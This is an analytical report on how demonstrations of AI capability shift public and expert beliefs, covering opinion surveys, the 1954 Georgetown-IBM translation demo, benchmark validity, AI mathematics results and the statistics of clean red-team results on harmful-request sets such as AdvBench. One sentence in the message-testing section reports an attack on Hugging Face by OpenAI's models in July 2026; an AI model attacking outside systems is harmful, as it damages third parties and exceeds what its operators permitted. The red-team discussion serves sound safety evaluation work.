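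ChatGPT was released between the two survey rounds, but other events in that period could also have affected public opinion. In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine argued publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and lost his job. In March 2023, prominent researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Anthis and colleagues had no comparison group that missed these events. They also surveyed different people in each round, so they could not tell whose opinions had changed or ask them why.

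Other polls differ even on the direction of change. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* found more worry in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that the share of US voters worried by AI has fallen over three years, to around four in ten. Fathom (2025) found that excitement rose from 32% to 36% over a year and concern from 30% to 33%. Fewer people felt equally excited and concerned, so opinion in that poll was becoming more divided.

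Some of this disagreement comes from differences in the questions. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults and found that 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all. That is compatible with Pew's finding a few months later that 52% were more concerned than excited, because someone can worry only a little and still be more concerned than excited. Pollsters also revise their questions. YouGov asked in one poll whether AI might end humanity, and later asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, so a difference between the two results could reflect the new question as well as a change in opinion.

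### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers can judge a new system more directly than the public can, and their forecasts changed substantially after ChatGPT's release. The research group AI Impacts surveyed them in mid-2022 and again in late 2023, when 2,778 took part. In 2022, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047. The second survey drew on more conferences and journals than the first, so part of the 13-year shift could come from asking different people, but such a large change in one year is hard to explain without the new models.

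The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected powerful AI much sooner than those surveyed in 2022, but in both years the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Similarly, when Brauner and colleagues compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public, the experts thought the 71 AI developments in the survey were more likely to happen but saw less risk in them. A demonstration that convinces people AI is more capable might therefore leave their views on safety unchanged.

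The answers also depended heavily on wording. The same 2023 survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to fully do every human occupation, which sounds much like doing every task. The date for a 50% chance was then 2116, 69 years later than for every task. The 13-year shift looks small next to that gap, but wording cannot explain the shift, because the question was the same in both years.

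Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suspect that the extinction questions in AI Impacts' survey reflect the interests of the group's funders, some of whom have supported campaigns about existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads the research, replies that at least one survey should measure whether most researchers consider the risk a concern. Both could be right. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3% of AI researchers in another survey named existential risk when asked to describe their biggest worry in their own words. A researcher can think a catastrophe has a 5% chance and still name a different worry first.

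### News, personal use and arguments

Opinion may shift after an event because people see news coverage of it, try the technology themselves, or hear arguments about it. All three happened in the months after ChatGPT's release.

Brauner and colleagues cite a study of newspaper headlines about AI, which found that coverage increased and became more negative after the launch. Headlines can raise fear without any demonstration. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK, political scientists at the University of Zurich showed some participants headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk. Those participants became more afraid of catastrophe, but people remained much more worried about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation.

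Most people learn about a demonstration from the news, so news coverage is partly how demonstrations affect opinion as well as a rival explanation for changes in it. Few of the people who know that AI disproved a conjecture of Erdős have read the proof. If a demonstration leads to alarming headlines that raise concern, the demonstration had an effect, but journalists chose much of what people reacted to. An experimenter could separate the effect of the demonstration from that of the coverage by showing some people the raw performance and others a news report about it.

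Personal use differs from a demonstration because the user picks the task. Someone who tried ChatGPT in 2023 saw failures that OpenAI would not have put in a launch video, and successes that nobody had thought to advertise. The Foundation for American Innovation found that people who use AI tools most are more optimistic about AI. Use may make people optimistic, or optimists may use AI more. If use does reassure people, it could offset the effect of frightening news, and polls would then show no change even though both had affected opinion.

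Arguments reached the public at the same time. In May 2023, two months after the open letter, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Pew's 52% came two months later. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Google searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak in the week of the statement. The international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Search figures measure curiosity rather than belief, but they suggest that reports of real harm attracted more attention than expert warnings.

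### Experiments with stories, messages and a talk

To test what makes reports of harm effective, researchers gave 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia a short story each about a risk from AI, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story described a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. People reported how concerned they were before and after reading. Both versions raised concern, but the stories about individuals raised it significantly more, which the researchers attributed to how vivid readers found the stories.

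Readers therefore responded more to single cases than to evidence about frequency, even though a single case can show only that something is possible. The most compelling story, and the only hypothetical one, was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. If demonstrations affect people in the same way, a vivid one could raise concern well beyond what its evidence supports.

But the participants only read about AI and didn't watch a system in action. Everyone read a story about a risk, so there was no control group to show how much concern would have risen just from being asked about AI twice. The comparison between the two versions is sounder because it doesn't require such a group. The researchers also measured concern right after the story, and it may have faded within days.

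Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends a sequence of messages that includes the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. The sequence starts with present problems such as jobs and data centres, moves on to the attack, then warns of future catastrophe and ends with proposals for regulation. The consultancy describes it as compelling to men and women of both ideologies. Because the attack is only one part of the sequence, its contribution is unknown. Listeners may have responded mainly to the part about jobs. When Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, jobs was the most effective of six themes and existential risk was the least.

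Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event about Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI is dangerous. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

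The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. People chose among seven bands, and the researchers represented each band by its midpoint, so the median rose 20 points when the middle answer moved up one band, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

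The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and 2 lowered it. This fits the idea that new information has less effect on people who already know a lot, though the groups are tiny and people rated their own familiarity after the event.

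The study had no comparison group, and its audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, the median attendee already gave a probability of 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, although the researchers' question, unlike theirs, did not assume that development would proceed unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered the first survey did not answer the second. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early, the measured rise is too high. Some of those who stayed may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Most importantly, the audience heard an argument and did not see an AI system perform, so the result is evidence that an argument can change some newcomers' views, but it is weak evidence about the effect of demonstrations.

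### The reported fall in fear of losing control

Some campaigners say that public concern about people losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. They attribute these figures to the survey behind Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which covered more than 10,000 people in the US and Europe. Such a drop would suggest that demonstrations have not steadily raised alarm.

The figures are poorly supported. Seismic's press release for the report mentions no such fall, and the only 67% in it is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI. The survey took place in June 2025, so showing a fall over two years would require an earlier survey. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic Foundation, drew on the same survey and on a British government survey from 2023, and wrote that concern about loss of control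 was "holding steady" at around 60%. That contradicts a fall to 36%, as does a poll of more than 4,400 US adults, reported by Futurism in August 2025, in which 67% expected AI to have consequences beyond human control.

A drop of this size can appear without anyone changing their mind. In the summer of 2025 the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 US adults how concerned they were about AI dominating humans. *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 21% were extremely concerned, 20% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. The total is 69% with the "somewhat concerned" included and 41% without them. The same people also answered a question about losing human oversight of AI, and *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* puts concern at 85%. Measured concern therefore ranged from 41% to 85% in one group of people in one week, for fears that a headline might describe in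 the same words.

Mixing up two scoring rules could therefore turn 67% into something close to 36%, though nobody has shown that this happened. Futurion's *Under ytan*, which repeated Seismic's survey in Sweden in 2026, counts people who are extremely or moderately worried about each risk, including the risk that AI will pursue goals of its own. A comparison over time needs the same question, answer options and cut-off in both years. Without those, the reported fall is not evidence that the public has stopped worrying. The steady 60% also does not support the claim that alarm is steadily rising.

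### How a forecasting group updated

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its mind for a different kind of reason. Its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 sharply shortened the group's forecasts, based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

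This evidence is much more closely related to the forecast than a chess match or a chat with a stranger would be, because the speed of AI research is part of what the forecast is about. Someone who infers from a mathematical proof that AI will soon do AI research has to assume that skill in mathematics carries over to AI research. The speed of research also directly affects when the forecast would come true. In a hypothetical case where the remaining work would take two years at the old pace, doubling the pace cuts it to one.

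An error in the estimated speed-up would also make the forecast wrong. If the true speed-up were 1.3 times rather than double, the work would take about a year and a half instead of a year, and a forecast for the end of one year would move to the middle of the next. One laboratory may also be unrepresentative of the others, and a speed-up in writing code may not extend to deciding which experiments to run. But the forecasters gave a date and a definition, so anyone can check at the end of 2027 whether they were right, which can't be done in the same way for the 52% of Americans who were more concerned than excited.

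### Movement, cause and accuracy

A researcher who wants to show that a demonstration misled the public has to establish that beliefs changed, that the demonstration caused the change, and that the new beliefs were less accurate than the old ones. For ChatGPT, the surveys of 2021 to 2023 are good evidence that beliefs changed. But they don't separate the effect of the product's performance from the effects of the news, the open letters and people's own use of it, and they can't show whether beliefs became more accurate.

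The accuracy of public beliefs is hard to judge because most polls ask about feelings or disputed risks. The Harvard audience moved further from the typical AI researcher's estimate, but its new beliefs are less accurate only if the researchers are right. The researchers' forecasts changed by decades depending on how the question was worded. Agreement with experts is a reasonable measure of accuracy where experts have a good record, but nobody yet has one on human extinction.

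Researchers can check people's beliefs about what AI can do now against its measured performance. An experimenter could test an AI system on a hundred ordinary tasks, keep the results secret, and show a random half of a large sample of people a real, widely seen demonstration by the same system. Everyone would then estimate how often the system succeeds at each task. If the people who saw the demonstration gave different estimates from those who didn't, the demonstration changed their beliefs, and if their estimates were also less accurate, it misled them. The experimenter could also ask everyone about AI safety to see whether the demonstration affected those beliefs, and repeat all the questions a month later to see whether any changes lasted.

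## When capability demonstrations carry over to other tasks

Whether people are right to generalise from a demonstration depends on how broad the system's abilities are. Some systems have turned out much narrower than a demonstration suggested, and others much broader.

### The Georgetown-IBM experiment

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, and reporters watched it print English translations almost at once. The New York Times put the story on its front page. Hutchins (2004) writes in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that machine translation has probably never had more publicity than it did then.

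IBM had built the program with linguists from Georgetown University. Its dictionary held 250 word stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. Six rules chose between the equivalents and put the words in order, mostly by checking codes attached to neighbouring items. For example, the stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle". The program printed "angle" if the ending that followed was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*.

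The linguists who wrote the rules also chose the sentences. Most of the sixty or more sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They produce alcohol out of potatoes" and "They obtain iron out of ore". None was a question, and none contained a negative or joined two clauses. About twenty covered other subjects, including law and military affairs, and these impressed the journalists most. They were also the least representative, because the team had written dictionary entries and codes specially for them. According to an account in Hutchins (1994), the vocabulary covered seven broad fields, an average of about 36 entries per field.

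Newspapers mentioned the demonstration's small scale but also printed bold forecasts. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought machines might well be translating important kinds of text in "five, perhaps three, years". One newspaper reported a projection that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with only about 17 times as many rules. Because the demonstration used a single small vocabulary, it gave no evidence of how the number of rules would grow as words were added.

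The linguists had fitted the rules to the chosen sentences, so the machine would have translated them correctly whether or not its method could be extended. Its success was therefore almost no evidence that good general translation was near. A better test would have used new sentences, written by an outsider with the same 250 entries. The experiment did show that a computer could run a translation program, when all earlier work had been theoretical.

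When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, its researchers examined the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it. Ten years of disappointing results led the project's funders to set up a committee, ALPAC, whose 1966 report was followed by deep cuts in American funding. One of ALPAC's main arguments was that people had to edit machine translations extensively, and it pointed out that the 1954 output had needed no editing, unlike that of later Georgetown systems. Hutchins calls this comparison invalid because the later systems had to handle far more than a few dozen prepared sentences. The demonstration first made people expect too much of machine translation and then made later systems look like a step backwards.

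### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher who later criticized the field, warned against assuming that a successful first step brings the final goal within reach. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy" and extended the warning to AI in general. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

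The reasoning they objected to runs as follows:

1. A system does a simple version of a task.
2. The full task needs only more of what the simple version needed.
3. So more work of the same kind will achieve the full task.

The second premise often fails. Bar-Hillel's example was the sentence "The box was in the pen". A translator has to know that a box can fit inside a child's playpen but not a writing pen, and can't get that knowledge from any rule about neighbouring words.

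The objection is too strong when people use it to argue that the goal is out of reach, because a first step doesn't rule out success any more than it guarantees it. A writer named Neil Macdonald called the 1954 experiment a "Kitty Hawk" flight, after the place where the Wright brothers first flew in 1903. Their first flight covered 120 feet, and sixteen years later aeroplanes were crossing the Atlantic. Wings still produce lift on a longer journey, whereas the monkey can climb no higher than the top of the tree. The first step alone doesn't show whether a method will still work as the task grows, so someone has to find out.

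Machines did learn to translate, but by a different method and several decades later than expected. Researchers originally proposed the Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, for machine translation (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Although critics of the 1954 translation rules were right about them, it was a mistake to conclude that computers would never translate well.

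### What a benchmark score measures

AI researchers now usually support claims about ability with benchmarks, which contain many more items than Georgetown's demonstration and which other people can run. Benchmark scores are still used as evidence of a wider ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. For instance, GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It sets school word problems and reports the share of final answers that exactly match the correct ones. The score could mislead if solving these problems takes something other than reasoning, or if the problems cover only a small part of mathematics.

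Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 41% relied at least partly on artificial ones, such as questions about the beliefs of characters in invented conversations. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, especially for ideas such as "harmlessness". About 53% of the papers gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

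Without a statistical test, small differences between scores are hard to interpret, even if the scores themselves are correct. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so another model's 83% could easily be due to chance.

Adding questions to a test reduces this kind of error but does not correct for unrepresentative questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles large numbers, and adding more AIME questions would not change that. Turing tests in which judges only make small talk have the same weakness when they are used to test intelligence.

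### Good scores that did not carry over

Benchmarks usually test an AI alone, but people often combine its answers with their own judgement. Andrew Bean led a randomised trial in which 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of medical situations and decided what was probably wrong and where to seek help. Three language models given the full descriptions identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home.

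The problem was partly that users left out important details and often failed to pick the right condition from those the model suggested. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a higher exam score would not show that they are, because the exam supplies all the details at the start. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* (2026) reports on a review of more than 500 clinical AI studies, nearly half of which relied on exam-style questions, while only 5% used real clinical data.

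AI-written code can also pass tests without being usable. Coding benchmarks typically run automatic tests on a model's code. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to be added to the projects. In a larger METR study in 2026, project maintainers reviewed AI-written code that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and would have rejected roughly half of it. Some of the apparent progress was therefore real, but anyone who read the benchmark score as the share of usable work would have overestimated that share by a factor of about two.

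An older case is a program that the American health software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its accuracy is usually measured by the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported figures of 0.76 to 0.83, but a 2021 University of Michigan study tested the program on about 38,000 hospital stays and found 0.63. At the usual alert level, the program missed two thirds of sepsis cases. It still raised alerts for 18% of patients, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Epic later revised the program and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

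Strong performance on science questions does not always carry over to research. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models scored 93% in 2025, above an expert baseline of 81.2%. On PaperArena, a test of research work, the best system scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for experts with doctorates.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers at Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute tested agents on open-ended research. They took two unpublished AI papers and asked their authors to write down the research questions. They then gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but gave them up after trying them on poor or synthetic data, and finished with more than half of their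 model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But most of the agents' failures, such as not recognising that a line of research was unproductive, were ones that benchmarks with automatically checked answers seldom detect.

### Abilities that go together

Despite these cases, a benchmark score can help predict performance on other tasks, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Psychologists study this pattern in people with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain many test scores. Kearns describes two studies, one by Burnell and colleagues and one by Ilić and Gignac, that applied factor analysis to language models. Ruan and colleagues compressed each model's scores on many benchmarks into a few numbers and used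 them to predict how it would do on new tasks.

Suppose that two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8 across models, and that a model scores two standard deviations above average on one of them. The best forecast for the other is then:

0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations above average

This forecast is typically off by 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1 for a forecast made knowing nothing about the model. One strong result is therefore useful evidence about other tasks, even ones that seem quite different.

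How far to trust the forecast depends on why the scores are correlated. Kearns argues that the main factor in earlier analyses is often a proxy for a model's size, because larger models tend to be better at almost everything. His "structured capabilities" model separates size from ability. Size affects a set of abilities, which then determine benchmark scores, with some measurement error. He fitted it to results from a public leaderboard, and it predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than methods based on size and benchmark scores alone.

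If Kearns is right, a higher score is stronger evidence of improvement on other tasks when the developer made the model larger than when it trained the same model on thousands of similar problems. Scores on different tasks may also be less correlated among the leading models, which differ less in size than the models on a public leaderboard.

A high correlation between two tasks also means that models that are better at one tend to be better at the other, not that any model is good at both. R&D World reports that the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Even if the best model at mathematics had also been the best on ClockBench, it would still have misread about half the clocks.

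### From the olympiad to the Unique Games Conjecture

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Scientific American reported that only 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher. A year earlier, such models had struggled with elementary mathematics.

Many people thought the olympiad result revealed little about the models' ability to do research. The mathematician Emily Riehl wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* that contestants have nine hours for six problems, while a research problem can take nine years. She added that the models often generate several solutions and submit the best, which contestants cannot do. Kevin Buzzard, another mathematician, recalled that he was no use to the researchers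 at Cambridge when he arrived there with an olympiad gold medal.

Other doubts were based on weaker evidence. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* showed ChatGPT getting 4,596 × 4,859 wrong by 6,600 and said AI lacked the logical abilities needed for complex mathematics. But a pocket calculator can do this multiplication and can't write a proof, so long multiplication is a poor test of the ability to prove things.

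Experts' estimates of AI's mathematical ability soon went out of date. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that AI had helped him with a proof but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper". *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt put AI's level at about that of a contest problem. Four months later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

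Some experts thought this problem was unusually well suited to AI. Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows hardly faster than n. Most people who worked on the conjecture had believed it and tried to prove it. Thomas Bloom said that AI often succeeds by persevering down paths that people have dismissed (quoted by Marcus in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*). The model's first counterexample had a growth exponent of about 1 + 10⁻³⁸, according to Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (2026). This exceeded Erdős's growth rate only minutely, but it was enough to refute the conjecture, and a human mathematician soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

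Bloom's explanation fits the next results less well. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, which Aaronson (2026) described the next day in *The Mathocalypse*. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. Computer scientists take this to mean that no efficient program can do it. Researchers had been trying to prove the conjecture for years, so the AI did not succeed by looking where nobody else had. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found that the proof introduces a completely new code, a mathematical device for representing information. In November, Aaronson posted a lecture in which Moshkovitz explained how the proof gets around the obstacles that had stopped earlier attempts.

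The release also said how many problems the model had attempted, which most such announcements leave out. OpenAI tried the model on about 4,000 problems, with about three hours of computing per problem, and it solved roughly 9% of them. OpenAI chose the problems, so the success rate might be different for a random selection of open problems. But 372 solutions across many areas of mathematics are much better evidence of general mathematical ability than one famous proof would be.

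Aaronson predicted that some people would still dismiss the solved problems as glorified contest puzzles and point out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of it made with Claude. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people on the internet quickly confirmed that the computer-checked version worked.

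Riehl had good reasons to doubt that the 2025 models could do research. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians tried AI on ten research-level problems in a project called First Proof, with mixed results. Scientific American found some mathematicians in shock, while one student who had used AI to solve an Erdős problem was "somewhat disappointed". The magazine headlined its report on the second round *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026). That round was a poor guide to the best systems of the time because it tested only publicly available models, a few weeks after OpenAI's internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture.

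The doubters wrongly expected the gap between contests and research to last. Riehl wrote that she would trust AI proofs only if a computer could check them, and that the technology was not quite ready. Fourteen months later, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came with a computer check. A Quanta Magazine reporter who began an article in autumn 2025 also expected AI's effect on mathematics to be limited, partly because the models the reporter had used were unreliable, but changed course while researching it.

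The olympiad result deserved more weight than the 1954 translations, partly because other people had set the problems and the problems were new, so nobody could have fitted the models to them in advance. The result was also one of a series of successes on harder and harder problems, which is better evidence that a method can be extended than any single success. In about a year, models had gone from struggling with elementary mathematics to beating most olympiad contestants.

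Success in mathematics may not carry over to fields that depend on experiments. After an AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers guessed in Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems* that a model capable of this could do "lots of other things". Defector's article expresses more doubt about physics, where experiments decide between theories, and mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That failure is weak evidence, because physicists have been failing at the same problem for about a century. The need for experiments is a better reason for doubt, since a model can check a proof in minutes, but someone has to make a new material to check a claim about it.

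Programming is closer to mathematics. A discussion on LessWrong, *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), took the medals as a sign that the models of 2026 would be better programmers, since writing a correct proof is somewhat like writing good code. They are better, but models were already improving quickly at programming, so their improvement does not show that the medals were a sign of it.

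### Uneven ability within one job

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. The table gives OpenAI's figures, two of them as reported by ixbt.com (2026).

| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
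| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

Someone who saw an agent monitor a training run and expected it to write serving code equally well would overestimate its success rate by 54 percentage points. Both tasks are part of the same job at the same company, and people outside the field might not realise they are different.

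An average over such different tasks also depends heavily on which tasks people give the agents. If researchers assign equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, the average success rate is 52%. If they assign three monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, it rises to 65.5%, even though the agents have not improved. OpenAI warns that part of its reported gain may come from such a change, as Infobae (2026) notes. The reported gain could also understate the improvement if researchers gave agents harder work as they came to trust them more.

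What counts as success also matters. According to The Rundown AI, a person had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's previous report, from September, and the report's charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. A reader who assumed the agents had worked unaided would have credited them with a good deal of work that people did.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete with a given probability. Naam compares METR's measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work. He attributes part of the gap to benchmark designers' preference for tasks that a program can mark right or wrong.

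Naam has a good case that the time horizon overstates present performance on messy work. His data are weaker evidence that AI will progress slowly. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, and raised it from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents with uneven abilities can also be very valuable. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the company's newest model than a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

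### Whether AI fails where people do

Human projection would cause few mistakes if AI systems found the same tasks hard as people do. The evidence on current models is mixed.

AI agents fail somewhat more often on tasks that take people longer. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of tasks twice as long. The difference in completion rates between monitoring training runs and writing serving code was much larger. The kind of work may therefore predict failure better than its length does, although OpenAI did not report completion rates for each kind of work at a fixed length.

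The problems that are hardest for people also seem to be hard for AI. OpenAI's October release didn't settle whether P equals NP, the central question of theoretical computer science, though Aaronson assumes that OpenAI tried.

What is difficult for people matches what is difficult for models less closely on easy tasks. In February 2026, a test asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and 42 said to walk, although the car has to get there too. The question may be partly to blame, since a person might also wonder why anyone would ask it. Models also misread clocks, which is harder to explain that way. According to a summary by the AI company TinyFish, a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Zhou and colleagues found that larger models still failed on easy problems, often with answers that looked sensible.

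Developers can fix such failures once they know about them, so any particular example may soon be out of date. The general problem will last as long as new failures keep appearing on tasks that nobody thought to test because people find them so easy. While it lasts, success on a hard task is good evidence about other hard tasks of the same kind, but less reliable evidence about the easy steps that a real job also includes.

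A demonstration of the hard step in a long task can greatly overstate how often an agent completes the whole task. If an agent gets one hard step right 90% of the time and each of twenty easy steps right 97% of the time, and the steps are independent, a viewer who saw only the hard step might expect a 90% success rate, but the agent would complete the whole task only 49% of the time.

### When carrying over is likely

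Suppose a company watches an AI agent fix a bug in a well-known open-source program and wants to know whether the agent will fix bugs in the company's own software. The demonstration is a better guide if the two programs are similar in programming language, size and age, and the bugs are of similar kinds. The standard of success also has to be similar. If fixes in the demonstration only had to pass tests, but the company's engineers also require code they can maintain, they will accept fewer of the agent's fixes.

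For a demonstration to carry over, the agent should also have similar help and tools in the new task. In the demonstration, an expert may have written a clear description of the bug and told the agent which files to look at, while a customer may only complain that "the page is broken." A demonstration can also understate what an agent can do with better tools. An agent that failed when it couldn't run the code might succeed at a company that lets it do so.

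A demonstrated capability carries over more readily to tasks where the answers are easy to check. Suppose the agent's fixes are right 80% of the time, and the company's tests accept every correct fix and catch 95% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 fixes, 80 correct ones and one wrong one get through, so almost 99% of the accepted fixes are correct. Without the tests, one fix in five would be wrong, and nobody would know which. For the same reason, Riehl's complaint about submitting the best of several attempts matters less for proofs, where a mathematician can use a proof checker to discard every failed attempt, than for many other tasks, such as medical treatment, where a patient can't try ten options and keep only the one that works.

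Finally, the company needs to know about all the attempts, and the most reliable way is to run its own trial. It could pick 50 bugs at random from those its engineers have already fixed, remove the fixes, and give each bug to the agent once. If the agent fixes 40, the company can expect a success rate of very roughly 70% to 90% on similar bugs. This trial would be much less impressive than a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but it would be better evidence of how well the agent can fix bugs in the company's software.

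## What a good safety result says about future AI

A company can estimate how often an agent fixes bugs by counting its successes. To judge whether a model is safe, people often have to reason from an absence of failures. A clean result is a safety test in which the testers observed no harmful behaviour. Suppose that a company sends a new model 520 harmful requests and it refuses them all. Someone who hears about this might reason as follows:

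1. The model did nothing harmful in the test.
2. So it rarely does anything harmful under the conditions of the test.
3. So it rarely does anything harmful in use.
4. So more capable models built in the same way will be safe too.

More test requests can strengthen a claim about how a model behaves in the test, but they can't show that people will use the model as the testers did, or that its successors will behave the same way.

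### From a clean result to a low failure rate

Suppose the testers think that the model responds harmfully either to a share p1 of such requests or to a lower share p0. A model with harm rate p gets through one request harmlessly with probability 1 − p. If the requests are independent, it gets through n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The likelihood ratio of a clean result, for the higher rate against the lower, is therefore:

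[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n

The closer this is to 0, the stronger the evidence for the lower rate.

Bandana Kaur applies this formula to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur credits the mathematics to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who worked out in 1983 how to interpret studies in which an event never occurs.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items. If testers think a model's failure rate on such requests is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, seeing no failures on the 520 items should lower their probability for the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result should lower it only to 44%, because a model with the higher rate has a 59% chance of passing every item and a model with the lower rate has a 77% chance.

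The table gives Kaur's figures for how many requests a test needs before a clean result favours the lower rate by 10 to 1.

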